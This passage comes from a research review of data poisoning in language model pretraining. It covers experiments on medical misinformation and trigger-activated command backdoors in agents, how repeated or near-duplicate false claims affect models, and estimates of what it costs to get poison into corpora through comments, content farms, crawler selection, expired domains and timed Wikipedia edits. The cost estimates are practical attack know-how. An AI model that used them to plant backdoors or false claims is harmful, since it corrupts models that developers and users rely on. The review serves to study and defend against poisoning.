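Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used longer texts and more dangerous claims. They had a language model write fake medical articles about general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than 100 dollars to generate. They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, mostly from an open corpus called The Pile. For six of the models, they replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the tokens with the fake articles. They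 trained the seventh on clean data for comparison.

The team gave the models short openings about a medical subject, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and checked hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for harmful advice. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

At the lowest poisoning rate, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took about 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. If the increase is in percentage points, the poison made about one more completion in 20 harmful. TechSpot reported that more than 7 percent of the model's answers contained false information at this poisoning rate.

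Developers who rely on benchmarks could miss this kind of poisoning. The team's tests included questions from medical licensing exams, yet the scores did not change. A model can still choose the right answer in an exam while giving worse advice when it writes freely. The experiment only tested completions from pretrained models, so it does not show how much of the harm would remain in a chatbot.

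Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes the rate must stay at 0.001 percent. If the number of documents matters instead, the original 2,000 might be enough. No experiment has settled this for false claims, because nobody has planted the same claim in the training data of models of several sizes while holding the number of documents fixed.

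### A backdoor that 250 documents did not plant

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether 250 documents are enough for other aims. The study looked at agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. These agents ran commands on a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them run a command of the attacker's choice whenever a trigger appeared.

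The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text from FineWeb, then post-trained them on clean data in three stages: examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The two triggers were a string that ordinary text does not contain and text that a user's request might include. Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the researchers counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one attempt produced the command.

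The table gives the results after all post-training. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two triggers.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% and 13.1% | 4.0% and 51.9% | 10.5% and 92.7% |

The zeros in the first row contradict Souly and colleagues less directly than they seem to. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiments. The row for 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. At that level the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in the largest model and almost never in the others. Hu and colleagues also required the model to produce one exact command rather than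 gibberish, and to still do so after post-training.

The middle rows are unreliable because each figure comes from a single training run. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent. With the same trigger and ten times as many documents, it averaged 4.0 percent over three runs, with results from 0.3 to 9.4 percent. Chance in training can evidently affect the result more than a tenfold increase in poisoned documents does.

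Once the backdoor had taken hold, clean post-training barely weakened it. With the more successful trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. Larger models were more vulnerable, whereas the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' study faded more in larger models. The two studies differed in aim and post-training, so the cause is unclear. Many developers end pretraining with a stage of higher-quality text, and Hu and colleagues point out that its effect on poison is unknown.

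### Which aims need few documents

An attacker might simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with that of a clean model:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

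Here *ε* is the poison rate, *P* is perplexity on clean text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus, so if the constants stay the same, an attacker needs ten times as much poison to do the same damage to a model with ten times as much training data. But both constants changed with model size and training length, so this relationship is only approximate.

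Halder and colleagues also proved that *a* would normally be 2 if the model's loss, its average prediction error, changed smoothly with the poison rate. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the model do almost no harm. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage, and very small amounts would be nearly harmless. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. The researchers suggest that the smooth approximation fails because rare examples account for much of what a model learns.

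Targeted attacks need far less poison, but they differ greatly from one another. Four of the experiments used between 420,000 and about one million poisoned tokens:

| Aim | Poison | Effect on the pretrained model | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (13 billion parameters) | 250 documents | Perplexity up by more than 200 | Not tested |
| Preference for a company or product (1.3 billion) | Roughly 10,000 short passages | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
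| False claims about vaccines (about 100 billion training tokens) | 2,000 articles | Harmful completions up 4.8% | Not tested |
| A chosen command after a trigger (4 billion) | 2,500 documents | 0.1% of prompts | 1.4% of prompts |

Competition from clean text probably explains part of the difference. An unusual trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A planted claim about Boeing, Airbus or vaccines has to outweigh thousands of ordinary pages. The command backdoor also used an unusual trigger, but it needed far more documents than the gibberish backdoor because an exact command that has to survive post-training is harder to teach.

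A few hundred documents are therefore enough only to plant a simple response to a rare trigger. Thousands of documents or passages can partly change what a base model prefers or claims. A reliable command backdoor took hundreds of thousands, and jailbreaking failed even with 100 million tokens. The changes that copiers are known to make, such as renaming a region or rewriting an account of a war, are claims in plain prose without a trigger. They are most like the planted preferences, which only partly changed the base model and, when written in plain prose, did not survive post-training in the largest model.

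## Does a false claim repeated on many sites have more effect than one page?

A false claim generally changes a model more when it appears in many training documents than when it appears in one. How much more depends mostly on how many other documents contradict it. The answer also depends on what counts as an effect, because a model may recite a repeated passage word for word without using its claims in other answers, or repeat a claim without being able to recite any passage that made it.

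### Exact copies

Researchers first studied repetition because models sometimes reproduce private or copyrighted text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped passages from training data by number of copies, from 2 to 900, and measured what share of each group a model could reproduce. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and the share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. On that pattern, going from 10 copies to 100 raises the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each extra mirror adds less than the one before.

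Most text on the web has few copies, while a small part has a great many. Kandpal and others described this pattern in 2022, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). The survey also notes that models memorise some text that has no exact copies.

These studies observed text that was already in the training data, and passages with many copies may also be easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each passage appeared. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. They could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.

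The dilution seems to conflict with the 250-document backdoor, which worked about equally well however much clean text surrounded it. The results may differ because all 250 documents trained the model to give the same simple response, whereas reciting a passage requires many exact details. A false claim in plain prose could resemble either case.

### Copies with small differences

Mirrors that survive deduplication usually differ a little from one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorisation. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and continued training four small models on data that included some of the passages and altered versions of them. They then tested how well the models' token probabilities revealed which passages had been included, and calculated how many exact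 copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. This gives each near-copy a value on a scale from 0, where it adds nothing, to 1, where it counts as much as an exact copy.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of a near-copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
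| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Two copies that each have a tenth of their tokens replaced have more effect than one exact copy. Inserting text did surprisingly little to stop the models from connecting the pieces on either side.

Suppose a mirror adds a 60-word paragraph to a 3,000-word paper. Nearly every 100-token passage in the mirror is still an exact copy of the original, so training on ten such mirrors would mainly make a model more likely to reproduce the original paper. The training data would also contain ten copies of the added paragraph, which the model might reproduce as part of the paper.

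Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage also had roughly 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Some came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ only in the name and a few details. These counts are estimates scaled up from a scan of 5 percent of the corpus. Ordinary text would have far fewer near-copies, because the team chose heavily repeated passages.

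Removing a document from the training data may change a model little if many near-copies remain. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models trained with and without particular documents. Among frequently repeated examples, those with more near-copies tended to have less individual effect (correlation −0.39). A developer who deletes one of 50 altered mirrors has probably removed very little of their combined influence.

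Shilov and colleagues concluded that memorisation depends much more on shared words than on shared meaning. Replacing 15 percent of a passage's tokens at random badly distorts its meaning, but the resulting near-copy still had 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, more than any of the paraphrases had.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found signs that a text's meaning has more influence on how stronger models learn from it. They made translations and lightly damaged versions of 1,000 documents, then calculated the direction in which training on each text would change a model's parameters. In small models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, a document and its translation produced clearly more similar directions.

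Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that larger ones might rely more on meaning, so the two results may be compatible. If so, translated copies such as the Pravda network's could reinforce one another in a large model even though MinHash treats them as unrelated. But similar directions of change are only indirect evidence that a model would learn a claim from translated copies.

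### How a repeated claim turns into an answer

A model may be able to complete a sentence copied from a mirror site without having learned what the sentence means. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested recitation and learning separately. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added passages they had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared once, some appeared ten times in identical words, and some appeared in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances.

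The researchers then tested whether a model could complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement combining several of the passage's facts. Each appearance of the passage immediately raised the probability of the right words, which then fell until the next appearance. The gain was largest for exact sentences and smallest for combined facts.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain remained *t* steps after its peak:

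$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}+t)-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}})-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

Here *ℓ* is the log probability the model gives to the right words. The starting point is just before the passage first appears, and the peak follows its last appearance. A value of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it.

Identical repeats produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the models forgot them faster. About 1,000 training steps after the passages last appeared, the gains were nearly equal. Models trained on reworded passages also completed paraphrases almost as well as exact sentences. An operator who copies one text to ten sites might therefore have about as much lasting effect on what a model learns as one who writes ten versions, if all ten copies survived deduplication, which they often would not.

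Chang and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one did, but that models gained no more late in pretraining than they did earlier. They attribute models' poor knowledge of rare facts to models forgetting a fact before another document repeats it.

Even a claim that a model gives as its direct answer may have limited influence on the model's other behaviour. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on text with 1,000 false statements per fact, such as a statement that Berlin is the capital of France. When the models had to choose directly between the true and false capitals, they preferred the false one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases.

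Tian and Rizoiu then used the models in a guessing game, in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than when the model had trained on 1,000 true statements instead.

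Some models showed the opposite pattern in runs with 500 false statements per fact. They still favored the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false one more often than before. A developer who checks only direct answers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of a repeated claim.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of any kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5 on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of those passages, or on neutral text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

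| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson. Some answers repeated the claim about the arrests but left out the inflated number. The passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, about 18 times the highest rate that Graf and colleagues tried. Results varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. The same posts scattered through a full corpus would have much less influence.

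### When documents disagree

An altered copy shares most of its text with the original. Suppose nine mirrors make the same change to one date in an article, and all nine copies reach the corpus along with the original. The ten documents are identical up to the date, so a model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would complete the passage with the false date nine times out of ten. When a user asks about the event in other words, the model's answer also depends on every other document that gives the date.

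Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do more than follow frequency. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

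The sum covers every error that the program generating the problems could have made. A model that only followed frequency would give the correct solutions 50 percent. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions received 59.0 percent when the errors were random and 48.8 percent when all the errors followed one false rule. Differences in length caused the small shortfall from 50 percent. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although one unusual false rule in a separate experiment did slightly worse than the truth.

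Models modestly preferred the truth to scattered errors but usually did not prefer it to a consistent falsehood. The result was similar with Wikipedia text. When half the paragraphs had each name replaced with the same wrong name every time, such as "Japan" for "France", models showed no preference for the true paragraphs. Mirrors that all carry the same alteration are consistent in this way, unlike the varied errors from Poison Fountain or bad scans.

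Frequency had a much larger effect than truth. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, they preferred the false solution in 90 percent. Arithmetic is a special case because one rule covers thousands of problems, whereas a planted claim about a company or village may not be part of any wider pattern.

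Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied individual facts that models already knew. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 subjects, written in styles ranging from news to social media.

| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
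| 90% to 100% | More than 55% |

Many of the other answers, typically 25 to 35 percent of the total, matched neither version, so the models often gave no clear answer even when every statement was false. A model's preference usually stayed the same for a long period and then changed suddenly. When all the statements were false, a visible shift took only about 100,000 tokens. However, the training text contained only these statements, so no other documents diluted the claims.

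Both experiments suggest that a false claim has more influence when it makes up a larger share of the statements on a subject. Neither measured what happens when a model first learns a real fact from the whole web and the false version appears in a handful of altered copies.

### Style and source

Repetition matters less if a model learns to give some documents more weight than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of each style, Llama 2 7B favored details from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts in 63.9 percent of tests, and over those from social media posts in 60.7 percent. It favored well-spelled texts over badly spelled ones in 59.5 percent.

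A content farm that imitates a newspaper could benefit from this preference when its claims conflict with casual posts. A mirror has the same advantage or disadvantage as its original, because both have the same style.

Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models favour styles that usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and added unattributed texts that supported one group of newspapers more often. The model then preferred that group's version of other people's lives, even though no added texts supported it. When texts supporting the novels outnumbered those supporting the newspapers nine to one, the model came to prefer novels. *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly reports that fine-tuned models learned to repeat the claims of whichever named source had been right more often.

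This kind of learning could protect a model against a content farm that is often wrong. It would be a poor defence against an altered mirror, because nearly everything on the mirror agrees with the original and with other documents on the subject. A model that weighted sources by agreement would probably give the mirror as much weight as the site it copied.

A model can learn to discount a site only if it can tell which documents came from it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each page's web address to the start of its text during the first 90 percent of pretraining. This made training more efficient and let users steer a model by putting an address in the prompt. Scrambled addresses without readable names also worked, which indicates that the addresses helped mainly by grouping pages from the same site.

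*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with page URLs needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Adding quality scores instead made no noticeable difference. These efficiency gains do not show that a model trained with URLs would discount false claims from poor sites. The fine-tuning experiments make it plausible that a model would discount claims from content farms, but they used a few clearly labelled sources instead of millions of domains.

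In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that asserted false facts but began with a warning that the documents were false. The warnings weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but not in more plausible ones. If this holds in pretraining, a joke paper such as those on bixonimania could teach a model false claims even though the paper states that its author made them up.

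Models do use source labels when they compare documents in a prompt, which is closer to retrieval than to training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse the preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) also put conflicting sources in the prompt and found that no model consistently trusted the right one.

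### A famous date and an obscure one

The same number of altered copies can be negligible for one subject and dominant for another. Suppose 20 altered documents survive curation. If *k* documents give a false value and *c* give the correct one, the false share is

$$q = \frac{k}{k+c}$$

If the 20 documents give the wrong year for the sinking of the Titanic and 10,000 others in the corpus give the right one, the false share is 20 out of 10,020, or 0.2 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take more than 1,100 altered documents, and at that share the models that Churina and colleagues trained gave the false version in fewer than one answer in ten.

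If the 20 documents give the wrong year for a fire at a village mill, and only two other documents mention the fire, the false share is 20 out of 22, or 91 percent. Krestnikov's models strongly preferred the false version when its share was lower than that.

But the model may learn neither date for the mill. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3 (5.93 trillion tokens), 22 documents would appear about 270 billion tokens apart on average. That is more than half the text that one of the OLMo models had processed before Chang and colleagues began inserting passages. A model could easily forget the mill between appearances and guess when a user asks about it. Few pages contradict an obscure claim, but it must still be repeated often enough for the model to remember it.

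Churina and colleagues found that concrete, well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to contradict this example. But their training text had the same mix of true and false statements for every fact, whereas on the web thousands of documents state a famous fact correctly, which protects it.

The calculation also gives every document equal weight, although a pipeline may repeat some documents and a model may learn more from certain styles. An inserted claim can be harder to count than a changed date. The bicycle guide's sentence recommending a brand of chain competes with recommendations for other brands, and perhaps no competing recommendation mentions the same brand.

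Nobody has yet pretrained a model on a real set of mirrors with a controlled alteration. A researcher could take articles that already have many copies on the web, change one fact in a random share of the copies, and run them all through a normal curation pipeline. Comparing a model trained on the result with one trained on the unaltered copies would show whether the alteration changed the model's answers, and not only its ability to recite the article. Varying the number of altered copies separately from the number of correct documents would show which matters more.

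## Are farms and mirrors a cheap way to poison a corpus?

Publishing pages costs almost nothing, but nobody knows what it costs to get them into a corpus. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, the search marketer Yesilyurt (2026) describes using a small OpenAI model to write 60,000 pages of statistics in under half an hour. The model cost about $10, the web address about $10 a year, and hosting was free. At these prices, the cost of poisoning depends mostly on how many published pages never reach the training data.

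If each attempt has probability *p* of putting a poisoned document in the corpus, an attacker who wants *n* documents needs on average

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{n}{p}$$

If the inclusion probability is halved, an attacker must publish twice as many pages to get the same expected number into the corpus. The formula gives only an average, and pages on one site tend to be included or excluded together. If a crawler never visits a farm, or a developer blocks the farm's domain, none of its pages get in.

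### Comments on other people's sites

Graf and colleagues made the fullest estimate of *p*, for comments an attacker posts on other people's sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with planted text, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's pipeline.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
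| The page passes rules about form | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5 percent of pages, so the whole estimate is

$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent. At 0.13 percent, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

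That figure counts pages chosen at random, most of which have no comments. An attacker could skip those and post on only about 6,300 pages. But the estimate also assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23 percent, let visitors post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, *p* would fall to about 0.03 percent and the number of randomly chosen pages would rise to more than 800,000.

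To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments. Real sites may have defences against automated posting that are not visible in the archived pages. The sampled pages were already in Common Crawl, but a new comment would be archived only if the crawler returned after the attacker posted it. The estimate covers one pipeline, and private crawlers may choose different pages.

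The planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiments, at about 50 tokens each compared with 1,680. Matching the total amount of poison would take 8,400 comments and more than six million randomly chosen pages. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would be enough.

Advertisements failed as a way to poison the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders that a script fills when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does. Most advertisements now appeared, but usually inside separate frames whose text stays out of the page's own code. The little text that did appear in the page's code came from Google's automatic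 suggestions or stray bits of script, not from advertisers. Because *p* is zero, buying more advertisements would not help.

### Pages on the attacker's own sites

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for sites the attacker owns, but the filtering tests by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough one for pages a crawler has already captured. Dividing 250 by the share of Poison Fountain's text that survived each pipeline gives the number of captured pages an attacker would need.

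| Pipeline | Share that survived | Captured pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | About 500 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | About 1,900 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.1% | About 250,000 |

These results are calculated, not measured on a real farm. They assume that a farm's text would survive as often as Poison Fountain's, which mostly resembles technical documentation, and that deduplication would not match the farm's pages with one another. The last row is especially uncertain because its 0.1 percent rate comes from a single text out of the 968 tested, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

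Even so, the 500-fold range shows how much the cost depends on the developer's choice of pipeline. Writing the pages would be cheap in every case. At Yesilyurt's price, a model could write 250,000 pages for about $42, but getting a crawler to collect them is harder.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses that its crawler might visit. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, its engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that new addresses come from the previous crawl, a small extra crawl and sitemaps. The database limits the number of addresses from each domain based on the domain's harmonic centrality. It drops addresses that the crawler has not come across for 13 months.

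For each snapshot, the software gives every address a score. It starts with the page's ranking, then adds a little for each day since the last visit and more if the crawler has never visited. It subtracts a little for each day since the crawler last found the address, and more if the page was missing or unchanged on the last visit. It discards addresses with low scores and takes the highest-scoring remaining ones until it reaches the domain's limit. Being new therefore raises a page's score somewhat, but publishing thousands more pages does not raise the limit for a poorly linked domain.

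In an earlier reply to Player One (2018) in *New to Common Crawl*, Nagel wrote that low-ranking domains are unlikely to be included. At that time the project excluded about 350,000 known spam domains, though Nagel acknowledged that it could not avoid spam completely. Another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, adds that the crawler uses sitemaps only for domains it classes as important. Some of these settings may have changed since.

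The limits do not keep obscure sites, or the machine-written text on them, out of the archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots. In August 2026 the two least central tiers contained 99 percent of domains and 70.5 percent of pages with a reasonable amount of text. Many belonged to small businesses and local organisations, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville. In the least central tier, 27.5 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 11.6 percent in the most central.

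But each obscure domain supplies few pages. Visokay and colleagues found a median of 9 to 28 per domain in the two least central tiers. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 20 to 55 domains to get the 500 captured pages needed for C4, 70 to 210 for the 1,900 needed for FineWeb, and 9,000 to 28,000 for the 250,000 needed for DCLM-Baseline. If each domain cost $10 a year, the total would range from about $200 a year at the low end for C4 to $280,000 at the high end for DCLM-Baseline.

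A real farm could do better or worse than this. Many small businesses have only a few pages to collect, so a larger farm might get more pages into the archive. Several snapshots could also collect different pages from the same site. But the medians leave out sites the crawler never visited, and a new farm could easily be one of them. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* estimates that the stable core contains only about 40 percent of the domains within Common Crawl's reach.

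Free hosting could make content farms a cheaper way to poison a corpus. Common Crawl counts a domain as the part of an address just below an official suffix such as .com, so every site on a free hosting service belongs to the host's domain and may benefit from its rank. This could help explain how the Slovak content farm in FineWeb2, which used thousands of free subdomains, got more than a million pages into a finished corpus, though nobody has tested that explanation.

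Publishing many more pages does not remove the limit. DFRLab found that the Pravda network's English site added pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them, even though the network was linked more widely than most new farms could expect to be. DFRLab counted 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites from Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

Getting such links may become a business in itself. According to Common Crawl, search marketers now use its domain rankings to judge how visible a site will be to AI. Yesilyurt built a free tool for looking up the rankings of about 18 million domains.

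### Private crawlers and the wait before training

Private crawlers may be much easier to attract. Within 12 hours, GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, had made more than 29,000 requests to Yesilyurt's new site, although no other site linked to it. Yesilyurt thinks GPTBot found the pages through the sitemap. In one three-hour period, GPTBot made more than 5,200 requests, compared with 11 from Google's main crawler. Yesilyurt checked that the requests in that period came from OpenAI's published network addresses, which rules out other bots posing as GPTBot.

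This was one site, but an older case is similar. In *Anyone have contacts at the Amazon or OpenAI web spiders?*, Levine (2024) reported that a deliberately useless content farm with six billion pages had received 2.6 million visits from GPTBot and 6 million from Amazon's crawler in about a week. In a later post, Levine wrote that Google's crawler had recognised what it was and visited far less than the site's size would allow.

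A crawler's request for a page is weak evidence that the page was used for training. OpenAI may discard nearly everything that GPTBot collects from unknown sites, and a pipeline could easily recognise 60,000 pages that repeat the same layout for 300 topics in 200 countries. However, these cases suggest that Common Crawl's limits are a poor guide to what private crawlers fetch.

The attacker has to wait for a model to be trained on a page, whichever crawler collects it. Dolma 3 used snapshots only up to the end of 2024, so a page published in 2025 could not affect the first models trained on Dolma 3. The attacker pays for the pages months or years before any result and may never find out whether a model trained on them. The delay also gives investigators time to identify the sites, and a developer can then remove them from an archive before training. But the attacker no longer has to keep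 the site online once a snapshot contains the page.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Attackers who don't want to depend on a crawl capturing their pages could instead change material that a dataset is already certain to use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten datasets that list the addresses of images instead of storing the images. When the domain in one of those addresses expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image to people who download the dataset later.

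An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The captions would have stayed the same because the dataset stores them, but Carlini and colleagues showed that changing the images could be enough. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy for each of several targets, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted for 60 percent of the targets. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack in practice. Six of the datasets have since added digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject changed images.

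This cheap method does not work the same way for text. Common Crawl stores the page itself, so buying a domain later does not change its existing snapshots. The new owner could influence only future crawls. Links to the previous owner's site might help with that, but nobody has measured how much.

Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but if the copying software reaches an article before they do, the false text stays in that copy. The software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the software copied the article. The researchers made no edits themselves but estimated from records of past edits that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English copy. For other languages, the median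 was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent.

At a 6.5 percent success rate, getting 250 altered articles into the copy would take about 3,800 edits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, which would probably stop an attacker long before that.

| Route | Effort for 250 poisoned documents | Why it could cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on other people's sites | About 190,000 random pages, 6,300 with comments | Most comment sections require an account |
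| Advertisements | Impossible | The text never reaches the crawler's copy |
| The attacker's own sites | 500 to 250,000 captured pages | The crawler may never visit |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | About 3,800 edits | Bans and limits on editing |

No moderator can delete a farm's pages, as one can with comments and Wikipedia edits, and each page can be as long as the attack requires. But comments and Wikipedia edits appear on sites that crawlers and developers already use, while a farm's pages still have to be found and selected. A farm could cost as much as a house if the targeted developer relies on Common Crawl and a strict classifier, though it is probably the cheapest of these routes if the developer crawls widely and filters loosely.

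### Does copying good text help?

Copying good pages helps most when the filters are strict. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, pages already in FineWeb survived all three pipelines more often than Poison Fountain's text did. If lightly altered copies of such pages survived as often, getting 250 documents through would take about 310 captured pages with C4, 290 with FineWeb and 21,000 with DCLM-Baseline. The DCLM-Baseline figure is a twelfth of the number needed with Poison Fountain's text. This comparison favors copying, because the pages had already passed FineWeb's filters once and Zhang and colleagues did not test them alongside their originals.

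In a real corpus, deduplication may also remove an altered copy. If the pipeline chose at random between each copy and its original, an attacker would need at least twice as many copies. New text costs a fraction of a cent per page, so copying now saves almost nothing on writing, which was its main advantage.

An altered copy also carries little poison. If a mirror adds a 60-word paragraph to a long paper, it adds only about 80 tokens of poison. 250 such copies would contain 20,000 poisoned tokens, about a twentieth of the amount in the gibberish experiments. A farm can devote whole pages to its claim and write as many different ones as it likes, whereas few claims would fit naturally into 250 existing articles.

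Copying has a clearer advantage when the publisher blocks crawlers, because the mirror then has no original to compete with. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6 percent of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025, while 9.1 percent blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The advantage varies between developers, because some publishers, including The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, block other AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements. OpenAI would then have the original as well as the mirror, while a competitor might have only the mirror.

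For most aims, new text therefore looks at least as cheap as copied text. Mirrors make more sense for a small change to an obscure or blocked source, especially if the attacker also wants human readers to trust the page.

### Is retrieval an easier target?

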